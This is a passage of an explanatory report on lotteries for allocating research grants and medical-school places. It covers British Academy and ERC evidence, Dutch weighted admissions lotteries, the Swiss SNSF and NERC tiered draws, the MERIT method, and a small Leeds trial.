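In the competition, only the two strongest groups apply, so the funder gets 200 applications. If the same 200 people entered a threshold lottery, 140 would pass and each of those would have a 43% chance in the draw. A researcher with a project worth 2 would then have a 17% chance of winning overall, which is enough for her group to apply. With 300 applicants, 180 pass and the chance in the draw falls to one third. The weakest group still doesn't apply. Applications have risen by half, 60% of them pass, and one in five is funded, which is close to the Academy's figures.

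The average value of applicants' projects falls from 3.5 to 3.0, and that of funded projects from 3.67 to 3.22. The draw itself causes about a fifth of the fall among funded projects. If only the two strongest groups had entered the draw, the average funded project would still have been worth 3.57. The rest of the fall comes from new applicants winning some of the grants.

### The test at the European Research Council

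Adda and Ottaviani tested their prediction with a change in how the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's largest research funder, divides its budget between fields. Before 2014 the ERC gave fixed shares to three domains (life sciences, physical sciences and engineering, and social sciences and humanities) and divided each share among the domain's panels in proportion to the applications they attracted. From 2015 it divided the whole budget among all panels in proportion to applications. A sociology panel had previously competed only with other panels in its domain, where reviewers also disagree a lot. It now competed with molecular biology too, where reviewers disagree less.

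The ERC's reviews were not available, so Adda and Ottaviani measured noise by how much reviewers at the Research Council of Norway disagreed. They used software to match 9,964 Norwegian applications to the ERC's 25 panels by their titles and abstracts, and compared about 40,000 grades. Disagreement was greatest in fields such as history and cultural studies, and smallest in mathematics and astronomy.

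After the reform, noisier fields gained applications, as the model predicts. An increase of one standard deviation in a field's noise raised its applications by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations and its share of the budget by about half a percentage point, from an average of 4%. Funding for the social sciences and humanities rose by 60%, while funding for the life sciences fell by 20%.

The result supports the claim that researchers respond to how predictable selection is, but it does not show how large the effect would be at the Academy. At the ERC, more applications bring a field more money, which attracts still more applications, whereas the Academy's budget does not grow automatically with demand. The test also used disagreement between reviewers rather than a draw, and it counted applications without checking whether the extra ones were weaker.

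### Other reasons for the rise

Publicity could have brought in applicants whatever their odds. The Academy was the first British funder to use a draw on this scale, and many researchers learned of the grants through news of the trial. Attention of this kind normally fades, but applications kept rising, from about 850 a round in the first year to 1,200 in 2025. Word of mouth about the draw may also have kept attracting people, so the continued rise does not clearly separate the effect of publicity from that of better odds.

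Grants also became harder to win elsewhere. According to Times Higher Education's *Stay realistic on research grant prospects, UK universities urged* (2025), success rates in some research council schemes had fallen below 10%. The overall rate at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for the research councils, fell from 27% in 2023–24 to 21% in 2024–25 and 19% in 2025–26. This may explain some of the later growth in demand at the Academy, but the first jump, of 32%, came before UKRI's rate fell.

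Writing an application has also become easier. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after the Academy announced its draw, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. In the model, AI tools lower *c*, the cost of applying. If they halved it in the worked example, researchers with projects worth 2 would enter an ordinary competition, where their chance would be about 7%. Applications would rise from 200 to 300, as they do with the draw. But the average value of funded projects would fall only to about 3.5, because the competition still favours the best projects.

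Most of UKRI's schemes do not use a draw, so its figures suggest how much applications might have grown without one. UKRI's *Statistical Publication* (2026) records a rise from 17,925 applications in 2019–20 to 24,172 in 2025–26, or 35%. UKRI says that generative AI and very high numbers of applications in some schemes are among the reasons it has changed its assessment since October 2026. At a steady pace, a rise of 35% in six years is about 16% in three, less than a quarter of the 70% that the Academy reports. The comparison is rough, because UKRI's total covers every discipline and includes companies applying to its innovation agency, and UKRI paused some schemes in 2025–26. Still, general growth alone probably cannot explain the rise at the Academy.

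The trial will not show why more people applied after the draw began. Clarke and Barnett can use the draw to measure how a grant affects a career, much as researchers could with the Explorer draw in New Zealand. But the Academy did not randomly assign researchers to a draw or a ranking. To learn why people apply, a funder could announce a draw in randomly chosen subjects and keep ranking applications in the others.

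### Whether a larger pool is a weaker one

In the worked example, the newcomers are weaker because researchers differ only in merit. If many weak researchers had started applying to the Academy, its pass rate should have fallen as applications grew, but it stayed at around 60%. This is not strong evidence, because if the first 850 applicants passed at a rate of 60% and the next 250 at only 40%, the overall rate would be about 55%, which is hard to tell apart from "around 60%". Assessors may also have changed their standard, and the Academy has no comparable pass rate from before the draw.

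Able researchers may stay out of a competition for reasons other than their odds. Adda and Ottaviani note that rejection can itself be unpleasant, for example because it is embarrassing. Researchers who mind rejection are not necessarily weaker than others. Suppose an applicant would give up a tenth of the grant's value to avoid the work of applying. She needs a 10% chance of winning to make an application worthwhile, or 18% if she would give up another tenth to avoid being rejected. A draw can make rejection less unpleasant. Shah told Times Higher Education that early-career academics seemed to prefer the lottery because they could tell their universities that they had passed the quality test and lost only in the draw.

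In *Focal random selection closes the gender gap in competitiveness* (2020), Berger, Osterloh and Rost tested a related idea in a Zurich laboratory. They put 420 students into groups of three men and three women, and asked them to add up sets of two-digit numbers for three minutes at a time. The students first earned a fixed amount for each correct answer. In the next stage, only one member of each group earned anything, at ten times that rate. Depending on the group, the winner was the highest scorer, someone drawn from the top three, or someone drawn from all six.

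Before the last stage, each student chose between the fixed rate and another contest of the same kind, which paid the winner six times as much per answer. Entering made financial sense for anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of winning. The rule *W* ≥ *c* applies again here, and the cost of entering is the fixed pay the student gave up. The experimenters compared each student's result with the others' earlier scores, so nobody had to guess who else would enter.

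| Who chose the contest | Highest score wins | Draw among the top three | Draw among all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 14% | 41% | 44% |
| All men | 49% | 48% | 32% |
| Women with above-average scores | 6 of 26 | 10 of 25 | 14 of 28 |
| Women with below-average scores | 4 of 43 | 18 of 44 | 18 of 44 |
| Men with above-average scores | 23 of 41 | 18 of 41 | 11 of 36 |
| Men with below-average scores | 11 of 28 | 15 of 28 | 12 of 36 |

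When the winner was drawn from a shortlist, nearly three times as many women entered as when the highest score won. Entry by above-average women rose from 23% to 40%. Berger and colleagues suggest several reasons, including a dislike of competing, underrating one's own ability and a fear of negative feedback. Women won 5 of the 18 contests decided by a shortlist draw and 1 of the 19 decided by the highest score.

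They conclude that the draw did not lower the quality of the entrants, but their own counts make this doubtful. Of the 18 additional women who entered, 14 had below-average scores. Some able men dropped out, as one would expect, because a student sure of the highest score could earn six times the fixed rate in the ordinary contest but only twice that rate, on average, in the draw. Altogether, 28 above-average students entered the shortlist draw, against 29 in the ordinary contest, while the number of below-average entrants rose from 15 to 33. A good shortlist keeps most weak entrants from winning, so the main drawback of a larger pool is the time applicants and reviewers spend on applications that fail.

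The experiment also offers a little evidence that a draw seems to have done little to discourage effort. In the compulsory contest, 44% of students in groups that drew the winner from all six members scored above the overall average, compared with 49% in groups where the highest scorer won. But the prize depended on the winner's number of correct answers, so working harder still raised a student's expected pay. In most grant lotteries, the size of the award does not depend on how good the application is.

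The experiment also used three minutes of arithmetic, which is very different from weeks of writing a grant application, and its groups of able women were small. The Academy's scheme doesn't show the same effect on women. According to SmartyGrants, they have remained roughly half of those involved, so there was little gap for the draw to close. The share of Asian and British Asian researchers grew most, but the experiment did not test whether a draw encourages them for the reasons Berger and colleagues give for women.

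## Dutch medical schools: a weighted lottery with a guaranteed place for top grades

For about four decades, Dutch medical schools filled places through a weighted lottery in which pupils with higher school grades had better odds, whereas the British Academy gives every application that passes review the same chance. Much of the effort the Dutch lottery rewarded was productive, because pupils could improve their chances by studying harder, which benefits them even if they never become doctors. After an outcry that the lottery ignored achievement, the government redesigned it, partly in consideration of how hard pupils would work.

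### Odds that rose with grades

Until 1972, any Dutch pupil who had finished the right kind of secondary school could study medicine. According to ten Cate's *Rationales for a Lottery Among the Qualified to Select Medical Trainees*, the government capped places as applications and costs grew, and began drawing lots for them. Grades did not count at first. Fluit, in *A winning lottery ticket?*, recalls losing the draw in 1974 and trying again in 1975, by which time it was weighted.

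In its later form, the lottery sorted applicants into six bands by their average in the final school exams, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 6 is a pass. Each band had a weight, which set its odds relative to the other bands. Ketel, Leuven and colleagues (2013), in *The returns to medical school in a regulated labor market*, used the records of the draws from 1988 to 1999. These are the figures for 1996:

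| Average grade | Weight | Applicants | Chance of a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 or more | 2.00 | 97 | 74% |
| 8.0 to 8.5 | 1.50 | 283 | 58% |
| 7.5 to 8.0 | 1.25 | 494 | 48% |
| 7.0 to 7.5 | 1.00 | 1,084 | 39% |
| 6.5 to 7.0 | 0.80 | 1,119 | 32% |
| Below 6.5 | 0.67 | 1,496 | 27% |

A pupil's chance of admission rose in steps. Raising a grade from 7.4 to 7.5 added 9 percentage points, while raising it from 7.0 to 7.4 added nothing. This lottery gave pupils a reason to study, whereas the NBA's weighted lottery gave teams a reason to lose. Pupils also had a large financial incentive to get in. Ketel and colleagues compared people who won their first draw with people who lost it, and found that doctors earned at least 20% more than they would have in their next-best occupation in every year after graduation. Twenty-two years after the first draw, the difference was almost 50%.

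The chance to reapply weakened the reward for good grades. Until 1999, applicants who lost the lottery could reapply as often as they liked, and 69% of those who lost their first draw did so. At the 1996 odds, an applicant willing to enter three times had a 98% chance of a place if they were in the top grade band and a 61% chance if they were in the bottom one. That gap is 37 percentage points, compared with 47 in a single draw.

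### A 9.6 that lost three times

Meike Vernooij left school in 1996, aged 17, with an average of 9.6. She had already worked in the laboratories of Erasmus University in Rotterdam, which promised her a place regardless of the draw. *Star student challenges lottery* (Times Higher Education, 1996) reports that the university withdrew the promise when it faced legal action. Vernooij then lost the draw three times before a rule for special cases let her start in 1999, according to Ramaker's *Selecting university students*. She became a radiologist and a professor at Erasmus, and told Aboutaleb in *The radiologist as a medical detective* that some people had thought the university's offer completely undeserved.

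The best pupils had nearly three times the chance of the weakest, so Tes' *Lottery costs top medical student university place* was wrong to say that the lottery gave no preference to above-average results. But grades above 8.5 did not improve a pupil's chances any further, and Vernooij, with 9.6, had the same 74% chance as a pupil with 8.5.

Until 1992 everyone in the top band got in, because the weights entitled the band to more places than it had applicants. The number of applicants then grew much faster than the number of places, and even the best pupils began to lose. At the odds of 1996 to 1998, a pupil in the top band had about a 1 in 55 chance of losing three times in a row. With around a hundred applicants a year in that band, someone was likely to do so eventually. In *Toelating tot opleidingen met een numerus fixus*, a policy paper he wrote as education minister, Ritzen (1997) counted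 15 applicants with an 8 or more in the 1995–96 round who had already lost twice.

### Why the line went to 8

In his paper, Ritzen replied to a committee led by the psychologist Pieter Drenth, which had looked for ways to give pupils more control over whether they were admitted. The committee proposed giving half of the places to the applicants with the highest exam grades, 40% to the winners of an unweighted lottery, and up to 10% to people with work or research experience.

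Ritzen accepted the principle of guaranteed places but set the threshold at an average of 8, higher than the committee's proposal of about 7.3 to 7.5. He feared that very many pupils would think they could reach the lower threshold, and that this would lead to an unbridled hunt for grades and more pressure in schools. At 8, he expected most pupils to see that they had no chance and only those capable of it to try. The 1996 figures support his reasoning about how many pupils would be near each threshold, since 1,084 applicants were in the band just below 7.5 and only 494 in the band just below 8.

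He also preferred a fixed grade to a fixed share of the places. Pupils would know the target grade in advance, whereas with a share they would learn the cutoff only after the exams, and it would differ by subject. The drawback of a fixed grade is that the more pupils reach an 8, the fewer places remain in the lottery for everyone else.

Ritzen kept the weighted lottery for pupils below the line but proposed steeper weights, to soften the drop in odds at 8 and keep effort worthwhile. The next table shows the odds under both plans for the 1996 applicants, based on the roughly 1,660 places they won. These odds exclude the committee's places for experience. The last column gives the actual odds in 1999, the first year with guaranteed places.

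| Average grade | Committee's plan | Ritzen's plan | 1999 draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7.5 to 8.0 | Over 90% | 58% | 52% |
| 7.0 to 7.5 | 18% | 39% | 42% |
| 6.5 to 7.0 | 18% | 26% | 33% |
| Below 6.5 | 18% | 19% | 29% |

Under the committee's plan, a pupil's chance of a place would have depended only on whether their grade reached the threshold. Under Ritzen's, it would also have risen with grades below the threshold. The old weights still applied in 1999, as Ketel and colleagues note, so below the threshold chances rose with grades as gradually as before. Reaching 8 added 10 percentage points to a pupil's chance in 1996 and 48 in 1999. Going on to 8.5 added another 16 points in 1996 and nothing in 1999. The reform therefore gave pupils a little below 8 the strongest incentive to raise their grades and removed that incentive for those who were sure of an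 8, including pupils with grades like Vernooij's.

### Did pupils' grades respond?

Ritzen had no doubt that pupils would respond to the threshold of 8, but no published study appears to have tested this, for instance by looking for an excess of averages at exactly 8.0. The counts in Ketel and colleagues' paper allow only a rough check. Between 1998 and 1999, the number of applicants with averages below 8 fell by 12%, while the number with 8 or more fell by only 2%. Pupils working harder to reach an 8 would produce this pattern. But the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, was still debating the bill in January 1999, so pupils had only a few months to respond. The government also limited people to three attempts that year, which probably removed more applicants from the lower bands, where people lose the lottery more often.

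The share of applicants with an 8 or more had already risen from 6% in 1992 to 10% in 1998. *How Different Medical School Selection Processes Call upon Different Personality Characteristics* reports a share of about 15% for the years around 2010. Some of the increase may be due to extra work, and some to self-selection, because a pupil with an 8 had more reason to apply once the place was certain. Teachers may also have helped pupils reach an 8, since the average included marks awarded by schools. Ritzen considered counting only the national exams, to protect teachers from pressure, but decided that schools could withstand it. Even a clear excess of averages at 8.0 would therefore not prove that pupils had learned more.

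### How the students did afterwards

The new law also let medical schools choose some of their students themselves, at first up to half. They could not use school grades for this, so they looked at things such as motivation and experience. An applicant whom a school turned down could still win a place in the lottery. One member of parliament complained about this in the 1999 debate, but it gave researchers a rare chance to study students whom the selectors had rejected.

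*The effect of curriculum sample selection for medical school* compared 940 first-year students by their route into medicine. Their average exam grades, again out of 10, were:

| Route | Year 1 | Years 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| School average of 8 or more | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Medical school's own selection | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Lottery, after failing the selection | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Lottery only | 6.5 | 6.7 |

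Once the researchers adjusted for school grades, the students with guaranteed places did no better than the selected ones. In year 1 the selected students stayed about a quarter of a point ahead of both lottery groups. In years 2 and 3 they were no longer significantly ahead of those who had only entered the lottery.

Findings on drop-out and motivation are mixed. According to *Non-cognitive selected students do not outperform lottery-admitted students in the pre-clinical stage*, earlier research at the same school found that selected students dropped out less often and earned higher grades in hospital training than lottery entrants. Another early study found that selected students were more committed to health care in their first two years, but their results were no better. When a school selected on non-academic criteria alone, the selected students did no better than lottery entrants before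 hospital training.

Wouters, Croiset and Kusurkar (2018), in *Selection and lottery in medical school admissions*, reviewed this research and called it inconclusive. The differences between groups tended to shrink over the years. In some studies, students who had taken part in a selection procedure did better than those who had only entered the lottery, so willingness to go through the procedure may identify the more motivated students. Ten Cate knew of no study that found a difference after graduation.

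None of these studies measured how hard pupils had worked before they applied. They do suggest that school grades, which the lottery already rewarded, provide much of the information that helps predict later exam results, and that medical schools gained only a little by collecting more information about applicants.

### Abolition and return

Parliament voted in 2013 to end the national lottery, and from the 2017–18 intake medical schools had to select all their students on at least two criteria. The government wanted to give applicants more control over their chances, give schools more say, and match students better to courses. Guaranteed places for an average of 8 also ended, because the government did not think grades alone would put the right student in the right place. In *Het is dringen voor de fixusstudies*, Bouma (2017) reported 46,542 applications for all capped courses, more than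 twice the number of places, although some people had feared that selection would put applicants off.

Selection gave pupils new things to work on. Erasmus Magazine's *Indirect discrimination?* reports that Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam asks applicants about voluntary work or playing the violin well, and tells them that delivering pizzas does not count. Aicha, a student who got in, worked extremely hard for an average above 8, but she also needed an acquaintance to tell her what to put in her CV and statement of motivation. Families who can afford them buy preparation courses for the selection tests. Learning what a selection committee wants to hear is closer to wasteful effort than learning chemistry is.

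These courses were among the government's reasons for bringing the lottery back. The explanatory memorandum to its bill, the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2021), also cites concern about the pressure on pupils and the education inspectorate's finding that capped courses had a less diverse student body than others. It puts the cost of selecting students for an average capped course at €52,400 a year, against €4,250 for the first year of a lottery, but notes that a lottery could become more expensive if more of its winners drop out.

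Since 1 September 2023, universities have been able to select, draw lots without weights, or combine the two. A weighted lottery must use at least two criteria, because the government thought that weighting by grades alone would favour pupils who can pay for tutoring. The government did not want schools to reject anyone before a draw, but the Tweede Kamer amended the bill to allow it, according to Delta's *House*. A school may therefore admit the best applicants, reject the weakest and draw lots among the rest. In the same debates, the old objection was raised again that a lottery fails gifted pupils who have worked their hardest.

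Groningen was the first medical school to return to a lottery, and filled all 410 places for 2025–26 with an unweighted one. According to Erasmus Magazine, the University of Amsterdam and Nijmegen have followed. Before the draw, Nijmegen only asks applicants to read some information about the course and the profession. Utrecht selects 59 students and draws lots for the other 238 places, and the remaining four medical schools select all their students. At the three schools with a full lottery, a pupil who passes the right exams gains nothing from higher grades, as in Fluit's first draw in 1974.

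The University of Groningen ruled out a weighted lottery. Its *UG framework for admission to fixed quota degree programmes* (2023) argues that equal opportunity and selection work against each other, so a school should not mix them in one draw. Niessen and Kiers (2024), in *Gewogen loting 2.0*, think that schools can mix them if they do it openly. They would give each applicant a selection score and a random score, and let the school decide how much each counts. In terms of Lazear and Rosen's contest model, the school would choose the amount of luck. Every improvement in an applicant's selection score would then raise her chance a little, whereas in the old lottery her chance rose only in steps.

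## Research councils that fund the top band and draw among the next

Dutch medical schools are now free to use a tiered lottery. Two public research funders have used one, but each defines the middle group differently. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) calculates which proposals at the funding line its panels cannot reliably tell apart. The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), which funds environmental science in Britain, has drawn lots among all the proposals in its second-highest score band. The definition determines how many applicants face the draw, and so how much the draw can affect who gets funded.

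### How the Swiss method finds the middle

Panels at the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) used to rank proposals by average score. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, proposed a replacement, because an average doesn't show how unsure a panel is. They cite an estimate that a funder would need 100 or more reviewers per proposal to detect small differences reliably, but the SNSF's panels have 9 to 29 members. An average also depends on who had to abstain, since some members mark more strictly than others.

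Their method has five steps:

1. Each panel member scores each proposal from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding).
2. A statistical model splits every score into the average for all proposals, the merit of this proposal, the strictness of this reviewer and random error.
3. The funder uses the model to calculate each proposal's expected rank, and a range that has a 50% chance of containing its true rank.
4. It sets a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford.
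5. It funds the proposals whose whole range is better than the line, rejects those whose whole range is worse, and draws lots among those whose range includes the line.

If *θ* stands for merit, the expected rank of proposal *i* is

1 + Σ Pr(*θ*ᵢ ≤ *θ*ₖ),

where the sum runs over every other proposal *k*. Suppose a proposal has three rivals, and the chances that they are better are 10%, 40% and 70%. Its expected rank is 1 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 2.2.

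Heyard and colleagues applied the method to the February 2020 scores for Postdoc.Mobility, a fellowship that sends researchers abroad for two years after their doctorate. Two referees had already picked out the clear winners and the clear rejections, so each panel discussed only the proposals in between. These are the decisions the method would support:

| Panel | Proposals discussed | Awards left | Funded outright | In the draw | Rejected |
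|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 11 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Social sciences | 18 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 11 |
| Biology | 18 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Medicine | 14 | 7 | 5 | 4, for 2 awards | 5 |
| Science and engineering | 18 | 6 | 4 | 4, for 2 awards | 10 |

In medicine, the funding line fell at the seventh-ranked proposal. The ranges of the sixth- to ninth-ranked proposals all included that line, so each of the four would have had an even chance of getting one of the last two awards. In the humanities, there was no reason to draw lots because there was a clear gap below the fourth proposal, although its panel members agreed with one another no more than those in medicine did.

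Heyard and colleagues call the 50% range a political choice, made to keep the draws small because lotteries are controversial. Researchers more often use a 95% range, which is almost three times as wide if the uncertainty follows a normal distribution. With that range, many more proposals would have entered the draw on the same scores.

Ranking by this method is only a little more accurate than ranking by averages. Heyard and colleagues simulated 500 ten-member panels, each judging 50 proposals whose true order the researchers knew. The typical error was about 2.1 places with averages and 1.9 with the version of the model they recommend. Several of the researchers worked for the SNSF, and they invited independent reviews of the method.

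### How often the Swiss draw lots

The SNSF tried out draws in its fellowship scheme from 2018 to 2020 and has allowed them in all its schemes since 2021. It first drew lots for project grants in mathematics, the natural sciences and engineering in March 2021, when 9 of the 278 proposals went into the draw, according to the SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*. This seems to be the only count the SNSF has published for an actual funding round.

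The SNSF has since made this kind of ranking routine. Its *Evaluation enhanced and standardised* describes a single procedure for nearly all schemes. Panel members vote without seeing one another's scores, and the SNSF ranks the proposals with a statistical method of this kind. The National Research Council, which decides on SNSF grants, then sets the funding line. If the line runs through a group of equally good proposals, the council may draw lots but doesn't have to.

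In 2011 Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court required random decisions to be transparent and credible. The SNSF therefore draws lots by hand, putting slips of paper with the proposals' numbers into opaque capsules and filming someone as they draw the capsules from a clear bowl. The decision letter tells applicants whether the draw settled their case, so those who lose at least learn that the panel rated their proposals highly.

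### Does uncertainty justify a draw?

The Swiss argument is that a panel should not claim to see differences that it can't. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove that this argument fails if the funder believes its own statistical model. The expected result of a draw is the average of the expected results of the selections it could produce, so it can't be better than the best of them. In the medicine panel, the sixth and seventh proposals were slightly more likely to be good than the eighth and ninth, so funding the sixth and seventh would give slightly better projects on average for the same money. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason for a draw, though a draw could still be worthwhile because it prevents bias or saves panel time.

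Their own reason for drawing lots applies to a funder that doesn't trust any model of its reviewers, and so knows only a range of possible quality for each proposal. If two ranges overlap, either proposal could be the better one. A funder with one award for two such proposals may choose the worse if it simply picks one. Tossing a coin gives it a 50% chance of funding the better proposal, whichever that is.

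Their method, called MERIT, extends the coin toss to any number of proposals. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that proposal *i* gets one of *k* awards. MERIT chooses the chances that give

max over *p* of min over *σ* of Σ *p*ᵢ·1{*σ*(*i*) ≤ *k*},

where *σ* is any ranking that the ranges allow, and the last term is 1 if that ranking puts proposal *i* among the best *k* and 0 if not. The sum is the expected number of the truly best proposals that win, and MERIT makes it as large as possible in the worst case. It also rules out funding a proposal while rejecting one whose whole range is higher. A threshold lottery can do exactly that, because it gives an outstanding proposal and a barely adequate one the same chance.

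Goldberg and colleagues also give an example in which a tiny change to one proposal's score switches the Swiss rule from funding the best three of ten proposals outright to drawing among all ten. Under MERIT, such a small change in score never shifts proposals' chances that much. Under the Swiss rule, an extra award can also lower some proposals' chances, because it can move the line so that it crosses more ranges and more proposals share the draw. In the SNSF's 2020 data, some proposals' chances would have fallen from 75% to 52% if the funder had been able to afford 90 awards instead of 89. An extra award sometimes lowers a proposal's chances under MERIT too, and Goldberg and colleagues prove that no rule can always avoid this and still do best in the worst case.

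The two rules made nearly the same decisions on real Swiss scores. The difference came from how the ranges were built, as the table shows for the 353 project proposals that one SNSF division judged in April 2020.

| Source of the ranges | Rule | Funded outright | In the draw | Chance in the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss statistical model | Swiss | 28.0% | 3.7% | 54% |
| Swiss statistical model | MERIT | 28.3% | 3.4% | 50% |
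| Lowest and highest possible value for each missing score | Swiss | 5.4% | 26.9% | 92% |
| Lowest and highest possible value for each missing score | MERIT | 5.4% | 26.9% | 75% to 94% |

The same scores put about 13 proposals in the Swiss draw with one set of ranges and 95 with the other. A funder that says it draws only among indistinguishable proposals therefore has to decide what counts as indistinguishable. With the wider ranges, most proposals in the draw are funded.

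In some tests, MERIT beat the Swiss rule by as much as 0.19 of the best proposals, but only on the worst-case measure that it maximises. When Goldberg and colleagues simulated reviewers who behaved as the Swiss model assumes, the two did about equally well. In later work on weighted lotteries, they recommend ranges for funders that want the draw to reflect doubt about which proposals are better, and their weighted lottery for funders that mainly want to limit the effect of any one review.

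### The British version: a score band

In 2023 NERC replaced its standard and new investigator grants with one scheme, Pushing the Frontiers. A panel discussed the applications in the usual way and sorted them into bands without a statistical model. NERC funded the highest band automatically, drew lots among the next and rejected the rest.

A band is easier to explain than an expected rank, but it doesn't reflect how sure the panel was. The size of the draw depends on how many proposals received the same rating. A panel that uses few grades will produce large groups of tied proposals, even if its members could have separated the proposals with a finer scale.

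UKRI (2025) counts 606 applications and 112 awards in the four rounds of 2023 and 2024, a success rate of 18%. UKRI's fuller analysis, *NERC ‘Pushing the Frontiers’*, compares these with four rounds of the earlier schemes between 2020 and January 2022, which received about 605 applications and made about 140 awards.

Applications to the British Academy's small grants rose by 32% in the first year after it introduced a draw, while the total at NERC stayed flat. NERC's total may not reflect how researchers responded to the draw, because NERC limits how many applications some universities may send. According to Imperial College London's *Pushing the Frontiers of Environmental Science Research*, NERC introduced a cap in 2015 for institutions whose success rate over six rounds fell below 20%. Bournemouth University's *NERC Pushing the Frontiers Call* (2023) describes the internal competition it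 set up in response, with its own peer review, to decide which application to submit in each round. Imperial had no cap but still reviewed bids internally to avoid one. If the draw attracted more researchers, internal reviews like these would have eliminated many of them before they could apply to NERC.

The internal contests also give researchers at such universities a reason to write well, because they must first convince their colleagues and that stage has no draw. In autumn 2026 Glasgow still required every application to the scheme to go through an internal process, according to the University of Glasgow's *NERC Pushing the Frontiers*.

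### Small effects on bias

NERC hoped the draw would make awards more diverse. Researchers from ethnicities other than white submitted 9.7% of applications to the new scheme, up from 6.5%, and the share from applicants with a declared disability rose from 1.7% to 5.8%. The share from people in their thirties fell from 30% to 24%, probably because the earlier schemes had special provision for new investigators. UKRI says other changes, such as its wider work on diversity, could also explain the increases.

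The next table shows gaps in success rates, in percentage points, with the more successful group named first. The last column gives UKRI's estimate of what a typical draw would have produced, since NERC could have drawn other names.

| Gap in success rate | Earlier schemes | Pushing the Frontiers | With a typical draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and other ethnicities | 16 | 9 | 12 |
| No declared disability and declared disability | 15 | 7 | 8 |
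| Men and women | 3 | 2 | 4 |

All three gaps narrowed, but chance could explain each change. UKRI puts the probability that all three would narrow by luck alone at one in eight. NERC's draw happened to favour the groups with lower success rates. With a typical draw, the gap between men and women would have been no smaller than before. Only about 60 applicants in the new scheme were from ethnicities other than white, so one award more or less changes their success rate by 1.7 percentage points.

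The draw could not have done much more, because panels had already rated a disproportionate number of applications from these groups as not competitive. UKRI calculated that even a draw among all the fundable proposals would have left most of the difference. To reduce bias in the rating, a funder has to intervene earlier. In New Horizons, a scheme run by the engineering and physical sciences research council, reviewers judged proposals without knowing who had written them. The gaps there tended to be smaller than in the council's ordinary grants, most clearly for ethnicity, but the scheme also differed in other ways.

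NERC removed the scheme's closing dates in early 2026 and said it was bringing its assessment into line with the expert review used by other councils. UKRI's *Pushing the frontiers of environmental research* (2026) invites applications at any time for projects costing up to £950,000. A draw is harder to run when applications arrive one by one, so the 2023 and 2024 rounds may remain the main evidence on the band. NERC's sister scheme for less developed ideas, Exploring the Frontiers, also used a draw, and NERC (2026) is now testing a different method there, in which applicants review one another's proposals.

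### How many awards the draw decides

Feliciani and colleagues classify the Swiss and NERC schemes as tie-breaking lotteries, in which a panel draws only if equally rated proposals straddle the funding line. They distinguish these from lotteries with a bypass, in which the funder plans from the start to award some grants by lot and lets the best proposals skip the draw. Both types fund a top group outright, so both are tiered lotteries in the sense used here, but they differ in the share of awards decided by lot.

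To find out how much that share matters, they simulated a panel of five reviewers judging 100 proposals. Each score combined the panel's ideal judgement, meaning the score it would have given with unlimited time, with a random error and a bias towards some irrelevant trait of the applicant. They then applied each selection rule to the same proposals many times and measured how closely the awards followed the ideal judgement (correctness), how little the awards depended on the irrelevant trait, and how evenly they were spread across applicants over all the runs.

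When the draw decided 10% of the awards, a lottery with a bypass was about as correct as ordinary peer review and about as unfair on both measures. When the draw decided 90%, correctness was much lower and fairness much higher, close to the results of a threshold lottery. Feliciani and colleagues found no publication in which a funder explained or evaluated the share of awards it chose to decide by lottery. They advise funders to set this share carefully and tell applicants what it is.

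The shares vary widely. The Swiss figures below come from applying the method to past scores. The Austrian figures come from Horizons' *An almost fair system under stress*, which describes a scheme for unconventional ideas.

| Scheme | Awards | Decided by draw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss project grants, one division, April 2020 | 106 | 7 | 7% |
| Swiss fellowships, discussed proposals, February 2020 | 32 | 4 | 13% |
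| Austrian 1000 Ideas | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| British Academy small grants | All | All | 100% |

NERC's draw can't be placed in the table, because UKRI's analysis does not separate the awards it drew from those it funded outright.

These results suggest that the Swiss draws change very little, and Feliciani and colleagues ask why a funder would adopt a controversial draw that gives nearly the same results as peer review. The remaining reasons are practical, such as shorter panel meetings. But a tie-breaking rule does not always limit chance to a small role. When only a quarter of the proposals could win and the quality bar was high, many of the best proposals tied at the funding line. The tie-breaking rule then spread the awards more evenly than a bypass lottery that drew 10% of them.

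The simulation uses the same 100 proposals under every rule, so it does not account for applicants who would prepare less carefully or decide not to apply because of the draw. If applicants did respond, the correctness of each rule could be higher or lower than the simulation shows.

### What people in a small trial thought

In 2023 the University of Leeds used a tiered lottery to fund projects to improve its research culture, and then asked the people involved about it. *Sceptics and champions*, by Davies and Ingram, describes how pairs of reviewers answered yes or no to six questions about each application, such as whether its aims were clear and its costs appropriate. Leeds funded the applications that got six yeses and planned to draw lots among those with five.

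Of the 26 applications in the main group, 14 failed, six won outright and six went into the draw. The first one drawn was expensive enough to use up the remaining money, so the draw decided only one award. The opinions that Davies and Ingram collected are therefore mostly reactions to the idea of a draw. Twelve of the 31 applicants and seven of the 14 reviewers replied.

Seven of the twelve applicants said the draw had not influenced their decision to apply. Three said it had put them off, and one of them had almost not applied. Nobody said it had encouraged them. Leeds received 32 applications, against 35 the year before, so it did not see the rise that the British Academy did. It had also changed its review process, and people who stayed away because of the draw did not get a questionnaire.

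Four applicants were not at all convinced by the reasons for the draw, and two were totally convinced. The organisers who settled disagreements between reviewers were much more positive, but they came from the team that promotes such reforms. Some applicants felt it was unfair to reduce careful work to chance. One winner said they would have been very negative about the draw if they had lost.

The reviewers' comments show how a draw can change the review before it. One reviewer realised that each extra application they passed would lower the chances of the others. Another, when unsure, hoped that a bid would still get a chance in the draw. If many reviewers think like this, the pass mark will shift, and applicants can't tell in advance how strict it will be. A third reviewer was unhappy that the proposals they thought best had lost while weaker ones won, which is the outcome MERIT rules out.

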